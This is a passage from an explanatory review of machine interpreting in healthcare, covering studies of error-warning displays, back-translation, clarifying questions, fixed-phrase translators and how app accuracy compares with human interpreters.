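Even with a good error detector, someone has to act on its warnings, and in an interpreted conversation that person usually knows only one of the languages. In the experiments so far, the most helpful displays showed senders, in their own language, what the translation of their message seemed to mean. The evidence on displays for recipients is more limited and less encouraging.

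The steroid example shows why it matters who sees the display. The doctor said "can't", and the app translated "can". This is what each display might show, if the software had noticed that the word was doubtful:

| Display | What appears | Who could catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | The Spanish for "can", underlined | The patient, if she asks about it |
| Overall score | "Good translation", because the Spanish matches the faulty transcript | Nobody |
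| Source transcript | "You can stop these tablets once you feel better" | The doctor |
| Back-translation (the Spanish translated into English again) | The same English sentence | The doctor |
| Alternative wordings | "can" or "can't", in either language | Either of them |
| Questions and answers | "Can the patient stop once she feels better?" "Yes" | The doctor |

The transcript, the back-translation and the questions work only because the doctor remembers saying "can't". The patient has nothing to compare them with.

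### Underlining doubtful words

The simplest display marks every word whose confidence score falls below a cut-off, much as a spellchecker marks misspellings. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, began by measuring how accurate such marks could be. They ran 90 English recordings through nine speech recognisers and chose the best cut-off for each transcript. Even then, about half of the marked words were correct, and about half of the errors were left unmarked. A real product would probably do worse, because it would not have the correct transcripts needed to choose those cut-offs.

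The researchers then had 36 German speakers correct transcripts of three-minute recordings while listening to the audio, which they could not replay. Participants cut the word error rate by 47% with no underlining, by 48% when about 4% of the words were underlined, and by 45% when 13% to 21% were. With the lighter underlining, people were more likely to edit an underlined word than any other, so the underlining directed their attention. But too few of the underlined words were real errors for this to improve the result. Of the 16 people who commented on the underlining, ten found it irritating and seven said they had started to ignore it.

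Those participants knew the language and could hear the recording. Someone who depends on the output is less likely to work out what an underlined word should have been. Underlining some words can also make the rest look more reliable than they are. In a 2008 dictation experiment cited by Hernandez and colleagues, shading doubtful words helped people find errors only when the confidence scores were accurate. People tended to trust the shading even when it was wrong.

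Deaf and hard-of-hearing readers often like the idea of captions that mark possible errors. *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience* (Samaradiyakara, Pathirage and colleagues, 2025) describes captions for augmented-reality glasses, designed with eight students at a school for deaf children. One student asked for errors to be marked "so I won't be confused". But Kuhn and colleagues describe earlier studies in which readers were keen on confidence markings before trying them, then found them neither useful nor disruptive. Some designs instead emphasise the words to which the recogniser gives high confidence scores. One study found that this improved comprehension, but others found no clear benefit from colour-coded text.

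### Choosing when to pay for a professional

Han and colleagues also tested two displays on people receiving a translation, in the experiment where they found that people mostly learn to spot errors visible on the surface. The researchers recruited 45 people online. Most were proficient in English, and their French ranged from basic to fluent.

Each participant worked through 16 short passages of recorded French sentences, with English translations that Whisper had made from the audio. Each passage came with a multiple-choice question, which an AI model answered using only the English text. The participant could first replace any of Whisper's translations with a professional one. In 11 passages, translation errors would make the model answer wrongly unless they were replaced. The other five needed no changes.

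A correct answer earned 12 points, minus an equal share for each sentence replaced with a professional translation. In a four-sentence passage, each replacement took off 3 points. A wrong answer lost 6 points. Somebody who accepted every machine translation would therefore score −6, while somebody who replaced every sentence would get every answer right but score 0. To do well, participants had to find the sentence that needed replacing.

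A third of the participants had no extra help, a third saw Whisper's transcript of the French, and a third saw highlights on the parts of the English that were probably wrong. This table gives average final scores, with the number of people in brackets:

| Help | Correct answers | Score, everyone | Basic French | Intermediate French | Fluent French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.58% | 46.87 (15) | 39.60 (5) | 30.00 (5) | 71.00 (5) |
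| Transcript | 67.99% | 49.80 (15) | 34.00 (4) | 56.67 (6) | 54.20 (5) |
| Error highlights | 70.00% | 38.53 (15) | 41.75 (4) | 34.14 (7) | 43.00 (4) |

Highlights led to the most correct answers but the lowest score, because people often replaced any sentence with a highlight in it. Working back from the averages, a correct answer earned about 7.8 points without help and 6.0 with highlights. If every passage had four sentences, people would have replaced about 1.4 sentences per correct answer without help and about two with highlights. The researchers describe this as over-reliance, which means acting on an output, here the highlights, that one should have doubted or checked.

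Whether the extra translations were worth buying depends on how serious a mistake is. If people had made the same choices but lost 16 points for a wrong answer instead of 6, the group with highlights would have scored about the same as the group that had no help. A hospital might be willing to pay for some unnecessary interpreting to avoid one wrong dose.

But a live product couldn't supply highlights this good. The researchers made them with XCOMET, an automatic evaluator that compared Whisper's translation with a correct English transcription of the passage. No such transcription is available during a conversation, and highlights based on a faulty one would miss the speech recogniser's mistakes.

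People with intermediate or fluent French improved with practice. Among those with basic French, accuracy rose slowly over the 16 passages, but scores stayed flat because they tended to replace more sentences to avoid the penalty. They could play the French audio but couldn't compare it properly with the English, so they probably had little idea which sentence had caused a wrong answer.

The transcript's benefit came entirely from people with intermediate French. Fluent speakers scored lower with it, perhaps because they read the French instead of listening carefully. People with basic French, who most resemble those who depend on machine interpreting, also scored lower with the transcript and only slightly higher with highlights. Each group had only four to seven people, so one unusual participant could have changed any of the averages. The transcript's benefit at the intermediate level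 was statistically significant, but the other differences between displays may be due to chance.

### Deciding whether to send a translation

Other displays are for the sender, who knows what the message should say. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested four of them in *Should I Share this Translation?* with 72 people in the United States who spoke English but little or no Spanish. Each participant read 20 sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. Bilingual annotators had judged that ten of the translations were safe and ten needed checking.

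Participants decided first without help, then again with one of four displays. Some saw highlights on the Spanish text, others read a language model's short assessment of the translation, and a third group saw a back-translation. The rest saw a table of AskQE's questions, with answers from the original English and from the back-translation. Matching answers appeared in orange and different ones in blue.

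| Display | Correct decisions before | Correct decisions after | Good translations approved | Bad translations held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 75.3% | 54.6% |
| Written assessment | 63.4% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 68.1% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Questions and answers | 65.9% | 76.5% | 84.8% | 68.7% |

(The last two columns show decisions made with the display.)

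Without help, participants held back only 51% of the bad translations, about the same as chance. Highlights were the only display that didn't significantly improve their decisions. They marked Spanish words, and one participant called them useless because they didn't show what those words meant.

The written assessment was easy to understand but sometimes misleading. After reading it, people changed a correct decision to a wrong one in 13.3% of cases, compared with 7.2% for back-translation and 7.8% for the questions. Yet they rated it as helpful as the other two.

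One participant who saw the questions said the colours helped with small differences, such as "mild" in one answer and "severe" in the other. Ki and colleagues consider this display the most effective, and the group that used it finished with the highest accuracy. But that group also started with the highest accuracy, and its gain of 10.6 points was slightly smaller than the 11.3 points for back-translation. Some of the improvement in every group may have come from looking at the sentences a second time, and the study had no comparison group that did this without a display.

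Even with the questions, people approved 31% of the bad translations. They also had time to read, which speakers in a live conversation often don't have. Generating the question tables took 3 minutes 48 seconds on average. If that covers all 20 sentences, each sentence took about 11 seconds, which is too slow for live interpreting.

The experiment didn't test receivers. They could at least read the highlighted words, and a language model could write its assessment in their language. But a back-translation into English wouldn't help the Spanish-speaking neighbour.

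### Why a back-translation can look right when the translation is wrong

People were checking translations by translating them back into the original language long before researchers built special displays for this, because many apps let them reverse the direction with one tap. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) tested this check with people who were having English text translated into Czech or Estonian. Seeing the backtranslation made them more confident in the translations without making the translations better.

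A later experiment showed that back-translation can still catch dangerous errors. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 physicians who knew no Chinese whether they would give patients Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences from emergency department instructions. The physicians first decided without help. Then 35 of them saw back-translations of the Chinese into English, and the other 30 saw one of three overall quality labels, such as "The translation retains most of the meaning of the source."

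The labels improved the physicians' decisions overall on a measure that rewards confident correct answers and penalises confident wrong ones. Back-translation made no significant difference on that measure, but it was much better than the labels at exposing the riskiest errors. One translation garbled an instruction about two antibiotics. Of the physicians who saw the back-translation, 94% correctly withheld the translation, compared with 53% of those who saw the label. For a sentence about surgeons draining a patient's knee, 91% made the right decision with the back-translation and 37% with the label.

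A label doesn't show a doctor what to check, and these labels were often too positive. Of the nine translations that bilingual physicians had rated as at least a moderate clinical risk, two had the best label and five had the middle one. Even so, the physicians who used the labels had more confidence in them (2.6 out of 5) than the other group had in back-translation (1.6).

Physicians did better with labels than with back-translations when the Chinese translation was good, possibly because translating a good sentence back can add an error that wasn't in the Chinese. A false alarm like this wastes time, but a back-translation that hides a real error is more dangerous.

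In another invented example, a doctor asks a patient from Madrid, "Are you constipated?" The app translates this as "¿Está constipado?" In parts of Latin America, *constipado* can mean constipated, but in Spain it means having a cold. The app translates the Spanish back using the Latin American meaning, so the doctor sees the original question. The patient, who has a cold, answers "Sí, desde el lunes". The doctor reads "Yes, since Monday" and recommends a laxative.

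The back-translation matches the original exactly, and the patient's answer fits the question. But a back-translation shows only how the software translates the Spanish, and this patient understands it differently. A question table like the one Ki and colleagues tested would not reveal the error either. Its second set of answers comes from the back-translation, so both sets would show that the doctor was asking about constipation.

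### Offering other wordings

Software could also show the words it was choosing between. A doctor who saw "can" and "can't" side by side could tap the right one. A patient who saw both versions in Spanish wouldn't know which was correct, but she would know what to ask. This works only if the right word is among the options, and it may not be when the software assigns a very high probability to the wrong one.

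Hernandez and colleagues propose adding a replay button and, for concrete things, a pictogram. Their system would start with French and Spanish. They haven't yet tested whether it helps. A replay would help someone who knows the language and misheard a word, but not a Spanish-speaking patient trying to understand a doctor's English.

Pictures can also bias the choice. Of the French sound-alikes *sans*, *sang* and *cent*, only *sang* (blood) is easy to draw, and people may choose it just because it has a picture. The researchers may therefore show pictures only when every option can have one. Negations are hard to draw, so the system would usually rely on text and replay for them. The researchers plan to count both how often the display helps and how often it leads somebody to replace a correct word with a wrong one.

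### When the listener can only hear the translation

Someone listening through earbuds may not be looking at a screen, but a system could still signal doubt by changing its tone, adding a phrase such as "the doctor may have said", or playing a sound. No published experiment seems to have tested any of these on people listening to live translation. *Spatial Audio Rendering for Real-Time Speech Translation in Virtual Meetings* (2025) tested translated speech in meetings, but it varied where the sound seemed to come from, not how certain the translation sounded.

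The closest evidence on signal sounds comes from dictation. In an experiment by Nowrin and Vertanen (2024), in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, 48 native English speakers read sentences aloud. A synthetic voice then read back what Google's recogniser had transcribed, and they judged whether it matched. In two of the four versions, the voice slowed down or a beep came first whenever the recogniser's confidence fell below a cut-off:

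| Playback | Correct judgements | Time to listen and decide |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Always slow | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only when unsure | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Beep when unsure | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

The only statistically significant difference was between slowing down when unsure and always speaking slowly. The study therefore doesn't show that slowing down when unsure is better than a normal voice, and there is no sign that the beep helped.

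These people had just read the sentence aloud and could still see it, yet across all four versions they located only 49% of the errors and 2% of the added words. A person listening to a translation has no correct sentence to compare it with. A slower voice might make the listener more careful, but it wouldn't help them work out what was wrong.

Changing the tone could also mislead people about who is unsure. If the app hesitates over the instruction about steroids, the patient may think the doctor has doubts about the treatment, especially if the app copies the doctor's voice. Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011), in *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, found that even without software in between, listeners' ratings of a speaker's certainty often didn't match the speaker's own. *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024) cites research showing that people find faster speech more credible, so an app could sound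 more trustworthy when it speeds up because it has fallen behind the speaker.

Adding words like "might" may not be enough to make people cautious. Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *From Delays to Densities*, gave 109 people temperature forecasts as speech, text or charts, and asked them to decide whether to salt icy roads. People trusted the spoken forecasts most but took more risks with them than with charts. Some of the spoken forecasts included words such as "might" and "could", short pauses and slower delivery of the numbers, but this hedging made no detectable difference to people's decisions or trust. However, both versions gave the same probabilities, so people had little reason to act differently. A translation normally comes with no probabilities, so a hedge might matter more there.

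Human interpreters can make it clear that the doubt is their own. In *Toward Machine Interpreting*, Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues (2025) give the example of an interpreter who adds, "Speaker may have said 'revenue'." They suggest that machines could also use screen messages or non-speech sounds to report technical problems, but they didn't test this. In the steroid consultation, the app could say in Spanish, "The doctor may have said that you can't stop." The patient would then know which part to question and wouldn't think the doctor was the one in doubt.

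False alarms would be more disruptive when spoken than when shown as underlined words, because spoken warnings take up time in the conversation and are harder for the listener to skip.

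## What can the system do in mid-conversation?

The software could stop and ask about a doubtful sentence before translating it, rather than give a warning and leave people to work out what to do. Researchers built systems that did this more than a decade ago. On sentences designed to cause trouble, one system's questions raised the share of problem words that came across correctly from 13% to 47%. In more ordinary conversations, a later version's questions took up time and didn't help people achieve their goals overall.

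### What interpreters do when they are unsure

Sperber and colleagues describe a series of steps that professional interpreters follow instead of guessing. If a minor detail is unclear, they simplify or generalise, for instance by saying "electrical appliances" instead of listing each appliance. If something important is unclear, they ask the speaker or admit they missed it. If poor sound keeps causing failures, they warn the audience or even refuse to continue until it improves. They can also go back and correct a mistake when they notice it.

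Asking the speaker a question is easiest in consecutive interpreting, where the speaker pauses for the translation. An interpreter in a conference booth usually can't ask, and an app that starts speaking within two seconds has a similar problem.

Fantinuoli sketches an instruction that would stop machine systems from always delivering their most probable output. If the recogniser's confidence is below 0.75, or the estimated translation quality is below 0.6, the system should paraphrase cautiously and add a hedge such as "approximately", or leave out the doubtful words. These thresholds are only illustrative, and he hasn't tested them.

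With the invented numbers used earlier for the steroid example, a system following this instruction would catch the wrong "can" at 71% confidence but miss it at 94%. Even when the system catches the error, leaving out "can" could make it worse, because "You can stop these tablets" would become a firmer instruction to stop.

Newer language models could ask much better questions than older systems, but *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that they rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer ambiguous questions, even though they recognise the ambiguity. It recommends training that rewards asking as well as accuracy. It is also unclear how far users want a machine to behave like an interpreter. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people might accept it when a human silently corrects a speaker's slips, but not when software does.

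These are the main options, and all of them let some errors through:

| Action | Who has to notice what | Cost in time | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the speaker about a word | The software has to suspect that word | Usually one or two turns | Errors the software is confident about |
| Read back important details | The speaker has to hear that one is wrong | A few seconds each | Mistranslations, if the software reads from the transcript |
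| Offer meanings or pictures | The software has to spot the ambiguity, and somebody has to know the answer | About one turn | Cases where the right answer isn't offered |
| Allow only pre-checked phrases | The speaker has to check that the phrase matches | A check for every spoken sentence, plus failed attempts | Wrong phrases approved in haste, and anything not on the list |
| Leave out or refuse a segment | The software has to suspect the segment | None to omit it, one turn to rephrase it | Confident errors |
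| Call a human interpreter | The software or a person has to realise that the conversation is failing | The wait for an interpreter | Errors before the call, and the interpreter's own |

### Asking about one word

The system can simply ask the speaker to rephrase, but this often fails because speakers don't know which part of the sentence caused the problem. Two American teams therefore built English–Iraqi Arabic translators that asked about particular words. *Can You Give Me Another Word for Hyperbaric?* (Ayan, Mandal and colleagues, 2013) describes one of them. After speech recognition, the software looked for doubtful words and chose a question to suit the problem. It asked people to spell names and to suggest other words for terms outside its vocabulary. If somebody mispronounced "demographics", it asked, "Collect some what?" It then merged the answer into the original sentence, so that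 "Where is the hyperbaric chamber?" became "Where is the high pressure chamber?"

In a test on 121 sentences, each containing one likely problem, the system got the meaning of the problem words right in 88 (73%). Of those 88, it then translated the words correctly in 54 and partly correctly in 23. In the other 11, the translation was still wrong even though asking the question had established the right meaning.

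Prasad, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Active Error Detection and Resolution for Speech-to-Speech Translation*, tested the other system on 103 sentences of the same kind:

| Problem | Sentences | Correct before questions | Correct after questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word or name missing from the recogniser's vocabulary | 58 | 4 | 25 |
| Word with several meanings | 18 | 4 | 10 |
| Words that sound alike | 15 | 4 | 5 |
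| Other | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 103 | 13 | 48 |

On average, fixing a problem took 1.4 extra turns. But most of the improvement came from words that weren't in the recogniser's vocabulary, so it couldn't have written them correctly. Modern recognisers can build unfamiliar words from smaller pieces, which makes this less of a problem. Confusing words that sound alike is closer to the plausible errors systems make today, and the questions corrected only one more sentence with that kind of error.

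Some questions are necessary even when the recogniser gets every word right. Hindi has different words for a maternal and a paternal aunt, so *Case Study* (2020) proposes that a translator should ask an English speaker which one they mean. *Interactive-Chain-Prompting* (2023) built a translator that asks such questions, for instance whether "you" should be formal or informal in French, but it handles only text.

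### Reading details back

In the steroid example, the app could ask the doctor, "You said she can stop the tablets. Is that right?" The doctor would probably notice the mistake, even if the software had not flagged the word as uncertain. However, the app would be reading from its transcript, so this wouldn't reveal a mistranslation. Asking the patient to explain what she will do would test both the transcription and the translation, but her answer would have to go through the translator too.

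Converser for Healthcare, an English–Spanish translator, let users correct its text and check a back-translation before it delivered the translation. According to MultiLingual's *Automatic interpretation for health care*, the developers emphasised checking because medical mistakes could be serious, and the health provider Kaiser Permanente tried the system in San Francisco in 2011. Evaluators observed 61 interactions, according to Seligman and Dillinger's *Adjusting Interaction Levels in a Speech Translation System for Healthcare* (2015). Of the patients who answered, 90% rated the system as completely or mostly accurate, but only 57% found it easy to use. The accuracy figure is weak evidence, since patients who knew only one of the languages couldn't have judged the translations.

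Staff complained about the time checking took, though a few liked being able to verify translations better than they could with a telephone interpreting service. The next version had a traffic-light control that let users check each translation before the patient got it (yellow) or skip the check (green). On green, they could still see the back-translation in the transcript afterwards, but the patient might already have heard a mistake. *Usability Issues in an Interactive Speech-to-Speech Translation System for Healthcare* (2006), by the same developers, describes a way to avoid repeated checks by storing phrases that need little further checking once somebody has approved them.

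### Choosing a meaning or a picture

When a speaker said "I am looking for the man in charge", Prasad and colleagues' system could ask whether "charge" meant command, payment or accusation. It asked only if its sources of evidence pointed to different meanings. The speaker is the right person to ask because only they know for certain what they meant.

The pictogram system that Hernandez and colleagues proposed in November 2026 would instead often ask the listener to choose. It would interrupt only when the reliability of the recogniser's best guess fell below a threshold based on separate recordings. A human reviewer would have to approve each picture for the whole phrase, not just for one word.

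The researchers plan to compare a plain transcript with one that offers alternative wordings and one that adds pictures. Test items will include easily confused pairs such as Spanish *pero* (but) and *perro* (dog). They will count a picture as a failure if it takes extra seconds without changing the result.

### Phrases checked in advance

A fixed-phrase translator avoids machine translation. BabelDr, which Geneva's university and hospitals developed, has about 25,000 sentences that human translators have translated in advance. A doctor can speak freely, and the software finds the closest sentence on its list. For example, "Is your temperature high?" becomes "Do you have fever?" The doctor sees that sentence and has to approve it before the patient hears the translation.

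*A Speech-Enabled Fixed-Phrase Translator for Emergency Settings* (2019) tested this with 12 French-speaking doctors and two Arabic speakers acting as patients. All 24 consultations led to the right diagnosis, although in four the doctor also listed other possibilities. The median consultation took nearly 14 minutes for a bladder infection and nearly 17 for kidney pain. About three in ten of the sentences doctors spoke never reached the patient.

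Half the doctors felt constrained by the tool. The test also suited the tool, because the doctors knew in advance that the complaint was back pain, and the researchers had made sure the relevant questions were on the list. The patients mostly answered yes-or-no questions with gestures, so they had little chance to mention anything the doctor hadn't thought to ask about.

Matching speech to a list also makes a system less sensitive to recognition errors. In *Helping Domain Experts Build Speech Translation Systems* (2015), seven humanitarian workers used a similar tool to put survey questions about malaria to an imaginary French speaker. The recogniser got about 29% of the words wrong, but only 7% of the sentences led to a wrong translation. But a wrong match produces a correct translation of a question the speaker never asked. Doctors using BabelDr can catch this only if they read the sentence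 before approving it.

### Leaving words out or calling a person

Bechet, Favre and Rouvier (2015), in *Speech is silver, but silence is golden*, argue that deleting doubtful words is less risky than translating them. Their software estimated whether a deletion would improve the translation. At a cautious setting, where it found about 10% of the wrong words, it cut the translation error rate in the affected sentences from 35.8% to 31.4%. When it deleted enough to find 30% of the wrong words, the rate fell only from 29.8% to 29.5%.

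Those scores may hide a new problem. In one of their examples, the recogniser heard "a scandalous issue" as "this candle is issue". Deleting "candle is" leaves "We have to avoid this issue", which scores better but gives no sign that anything is missing. A listener who heard the uncut version would probably have asked what "candle" meant. Refusing to translate and asking the speaker to rephrase takes longer but doesn't hide the gap.

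None of these projects tested an automatic handover to a human interpreter, the obvious next step when questions don't work. After three failed attempts to fix an error, one of the English–Arabic systems stopped asking and went ahead anyway, though that would have been a sensible point to call an interpreter. The BabelDr study put the price of telephone interpreting in Switzerland at 3 francs a minute, and interpreters weren't always available for some languages.

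### When a question is worth the interruption

The earlier priority formula multiplied the chance of an error by its harm. Deciding whether to interrupt also depends on whether the question would work and what it would cost:

interrupt if chance of error × harm × chance that asking catches it > cost of asking

Suppose that one short question costs 1 point. All of these numbers are invented:

| | Drug dose | Small talk |
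|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 2% | 40% |
| Harm if wrong | 1,000 points | 2 points |
| Chance that asking catches it | 60% | 60% |
| Expected benefit of asking | 12 points | 0.48 points |
| Decision | Ask | Carry on |

The app should ask about the dose, even though the small talk is twenty times as likely to be wrong. With these numbers, asking about a dose is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above about 0.17%, so the app should read back nearly every dose, however high the recogniser's confidence score. This avoids the problem of confident errors, as long as the software detects that the sentence contains a dose.

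The chance of catching the error matters just as much. In the *constipado* example, asking the doctor to confirm "Are you constipated?" would have almost no benefit, no matter how much harm the error could do, because the English question was already correct.

The same calculation can compare asking a question with handing over to an interpreter. Suppose that calling an interpreter carries a penalty of 60 points and catches 95% of errors. For the dose with a 2% chance of error, the expected benefit is 19 points, so the call isn't worth making. If bad sound raises the chance of an error to 20%, the expected net gain is 119 points from asking a question and 130 from calling an interpreter.

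Choosing the numbers is the hard part. A clinic would have to decide how many interruptions it would accept to prevent one wrong dose, and the tenth interruption in a conversation is probably more disruptive than the first. A question can also cause an error if it leads someone to replace a correct word with a wrong one.

### Do the interruptions do more harm than good?

An obvious objection is that constant questions break up a conversation until people stop using the tool. The best evidence comes from Kumar, Hewavitharana and colleagues (2015), in *Error-Tolerant Speech-to-Speech Translation*, who report a test of a later version of Prasad and colleagues' system. In January 2015, nine pairs of English and Iraqi Arabic speakers used it to work through scenarios such as finding out about disaster damage. Each pair had one two-hour session with clarifying questions and one without. Six judges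 rated each conversation from −3 to +3:

| | With questions | Without questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 113 | 125 |
| Average length | 396 seconds | 378 seconds |
| English speaker's turns per conversation | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| Goal achieved | 2.27 | 2.40 |
| Translation quality | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| Goal achieved, difficult scenarios | 2.10 | 2.00 |
| Goal achieved, easy scenarios | 2.47 | 2.73 |

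The system asked 420 questions, nearly four per conversation, but its detector found only 30% of the misrecognised English words and 24% of the Arabic ones. Some questions were pointless, such as one asking whether "Yeah" at the start of a speaker's sentence was a name.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that questions help only in difficult conversations. That would fit the decision rule, but the way they defined difficult scenarios weakens the evidence. They counted a scenario as difficult if its score was below average in the sessions without questions. Some of those scores would have been low by chance, so we would expect higher scores in the sessions with questions even if the questions did nothing. For the same reason, questions would look harmful in the easy scenarios.

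They suggest letting users turn the questions on when needed, but point out that this assumes users can tell when the system is performing poorly. The museum visitors with little or no Spanish mostly couldn't tell when a translation had the wrong meaning.

Other projects also found that checking got in the way. Bechet and colleagues say the system Ayan's team built tended to ask too many questions, which slowed people down. At Kaiser Permanente, some hospital patients declined to use the translator, but the evaluators had no data on why. None of these studies followed people long enough to show whether interruptions make them give up on a tool.

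## When is an AI intermediary better than the alternative?

When a patient and doctor don't share a language, the evidence favours a well-trained interpreter over a translation app for anything complicated. But often the only alternative to the app is a relative, a nurse who knows some of the language, or nobody at all. The app may then be the safer choice, at least in languages it handles well.

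### What patients get now

St James's Hospital in Dublin hired interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, about 26 times a day (Mc Donagh, 2026, *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*). Most jobs took less than an hour, but the vast majority required an interpreter to travel to the hospital. Tallaght University Hospital, also in Dublin, needed interpreters in 64 languages over 17 months (BreakingNews.ie, *Dublin hospital hired interpreters for foreign-language patients nearly 11,000 times*), and no hospital can keep speakers of that many languages on site all night.

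Many patients go without a professional interpreter. Almost 700,000 people in North West London don't speak English as their main language, and Imperial College London reports that professional interpreters are not consistently used there, particularly when patients go home with advice about medicines and follow-up care. Families often get this information in English or through informal translation that nobody has checked. The Linguist, a magazine for language professionals, describes NHS doctors who used online translation for vaccinations in 2018 because of cost, lack of time and difficulty finding interpreters. One of them said it was "better than me struggling".

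Booking a professional interpreter doesn't always work. UCSF (2022) describes a doctor in Phoenix whose patient spoke Taiwanese and was in pain after a caesarean. The telephone interpreter spoke a different dialect, so the doctor and patient typed messages into Google Translate instead.

*Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) cites a review in which adults who didn't share a language with their clinicians were more likely to be readmitted or return to the emergency department. The gap was smaller when they had access to verified interpreting.

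Emerson (2026) argues in *Lost in translation*, an Irish Times column of 3 December, that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. The column lists St James's among its subjects, so the background is probably a request for quotations that the hospital issued in July. The hospital wanted a tool that frontline staff could use immediately when they urgently needed to be understood, and also for quick questions about medical history.

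An emergency department is a demanding test of a tool's speed and convenience, but silent errors are hard to discover there because staff are busy and many patients leave within hours. A tool could seem to work well because nobody finds its mistakes. There seem to be no published error rates for AI interpreting at St James's.

The hospital's languages also matter, because Ukrainian and Russian accounted for 36% of its bookings, while much of the encouraging evidence on AI translation is for Spanish. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, by Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on written emergency discharge instructions. Both tools were accurate on at least 90% of sentences in Spanish and Chinese, but were less accurate in Russian. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

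### How accurate are human interpreters?

In a study published in 2012, researchers recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to two children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. They counted 1,884 interpreting errors, about 33 per visit. Of the errors professional interpreters made, 12% could have affected the patient's care, compared with 22% for untrained interpreters such as relatives and 20% when there was no interpreter.

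Training made a large difference. Professionals with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, 2% of them potentially harmful. Those with less training made a median of 33, 12% of them potentially harmful. Multiplying these figures gives about one potentially harmful error every four visits for the first group and four per visit for the second. These estimates are rough because they combine a median with an overall percentage. Years of experience had no clear association with errors.

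Professional interpreters can differ widely in accuracy. In *Language Matters*, Hurley O'Dwyer (2025) called for existing interpreters in Ireland to get support in obtaining formal qualifications.

Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues (2015), in *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance*, analysed 32 visits by Spanish-speaking adults to a Californian clinic, recorded in 2005. They divided the conversations into segments, each a continuous stretch of speech:

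| | Professional in person | Professional by video | Ad hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 5 | 22 | 5 |
| Segments with an error | 25% | 23% | 54% |
| Segments with an omission | 16% | 16% | 33% |
| Segments where the interpreter answered for someone | 1% | 1% | 16% |
| Patients' rating of the interpreting, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.4 |

Doctors judged that 7.1% of the errors, or about two per visit, were moderately or highly significant. One doctor said a patient could take two extra-strength Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter said every four, which could bring the daily dose to 6 grams of paracetamol.

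The ad hoc interpreters were a nurse and four adult children of patients. They made errors twice as often as the professionals who attended in person, but patients gave both groups the same average rating. Clinicians' ratings didn't differ significantly either. This is weak evidence, with only five visits in each group, but it suggests that people have trouble spotting a bad human interpreter too. Nápoles and colleagues also couldn't show that in-person professionals made fewer serious errors than ad hoc interpreters, though the sample was far too small to tell whether they did.

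None of these rates can be compared directly with those for AI, because each study counted errors differently. Feinberg and colleagues gave an app and professionals the same passages, and the app did much worse, but the researchers didn't test relatives. Briva-Iglesias cites a 2025 study in which professionals and clinicians who spoke the patient's language generally did better than informal interpreters and most digital tools in complex care. It is still unclear whether a current app is better than a patient's relative.

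### Filling gaps or replacing people

The benefit of an app depends on what it replaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that serious misunderstandings occur in 5% of visits with a professional interpreter, 12% with an app, and 20% when people get by with relatives or gestures. This table shows the expected number per 100 visits at two hospitals:

| Professionals available for | No app | App only when there is no professional | App for everyone |
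|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 visits | 14 | 9.2 | 12 |
| 80 of 100 visits | 8 | 6.4 | 12 |

Using the app to fill gaps helps both hospitals. Using it for everyone is slightly better than the current arrangement at the first hospital, but causes 50% more misunderstandings at the second. A hospital that buys an app for emergencies and then cuts its interpreting budget could go from using it to fill gaps (third column) to using it for everyone (fourth column) without anyone deciding to make that change.

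An app may also be worse than a fluent relative in some languages. The one Feinberg and colleagues tested did badly in Burmese. But relatives can have their own reasons for changing a message, and patients may not want to discuss abuse or sexual health through their children.

The table doesn't show that some misunderstandings are easier to notice than others. A doctor and patient who rely on gestures know that they have barely understood each other, so the doctor may order another test or keep looking for an interpreter. An app can leave them both wrongly confident that they have understood. It could therefore reduce the number of misunderstandings but make the remaining ones more dangerous.

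The stakes can change within a single visit. *The Linguist* also describes a Syrian refugee in Britain who had a life-threatening bleed after giving birth in 2022. When she woke from an emergency caesarean, staff used Google Translate to tell her that she needed another operation and might have a hysterectomy, to which *The Linguist* says she did not consent. An app may be good enough for asking where a patient hurts, but consent to irreversible surgery needs a much higher standard of interpreting.

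Specialist Language Courses describes interviews in which patients wanted to choose the kind of interpreting that suited each conversation. Their preferences matter for privacy and comfort, but patients who don't know the other language can't easily tell which option is more accurate.

### What a professional can do that an app usually doesn't

A good interpreter can ask what somebody meant. A BMJ blog post describes a patient called Willie, whose relatives said he was *intoxicado*. They meant he had food poisoning, but doctors took the word to mean "intoxicated". According to the post, a professional would have asked more questions before choosing a word. An app could be designed to ask too, but current products typically give their best guess.

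An interpreter is also an identifiable person who can explain a decision afterwards. Employers can retrain or stop hiring interpreters who make serious mistakes. This accountability gives interpreters a reason to admit doubt and hospitals a way to act on complaints, but it doesn't make an individual error easier to notice.

A fault in an AI system can affect far more people than one interpreter's bad habit. Suppose 100 common medical instructions are each used in 10,000 consultations a year. If human interpreters make mistakes at random 2% of the time, they make 20,000 errors, about 200 for each instruction. An app that translates 99 of the instructions perfectly but always gets the other one wrong makes half as many errors, 10,000, but every patient who needs that instruction gets a wrong translation.

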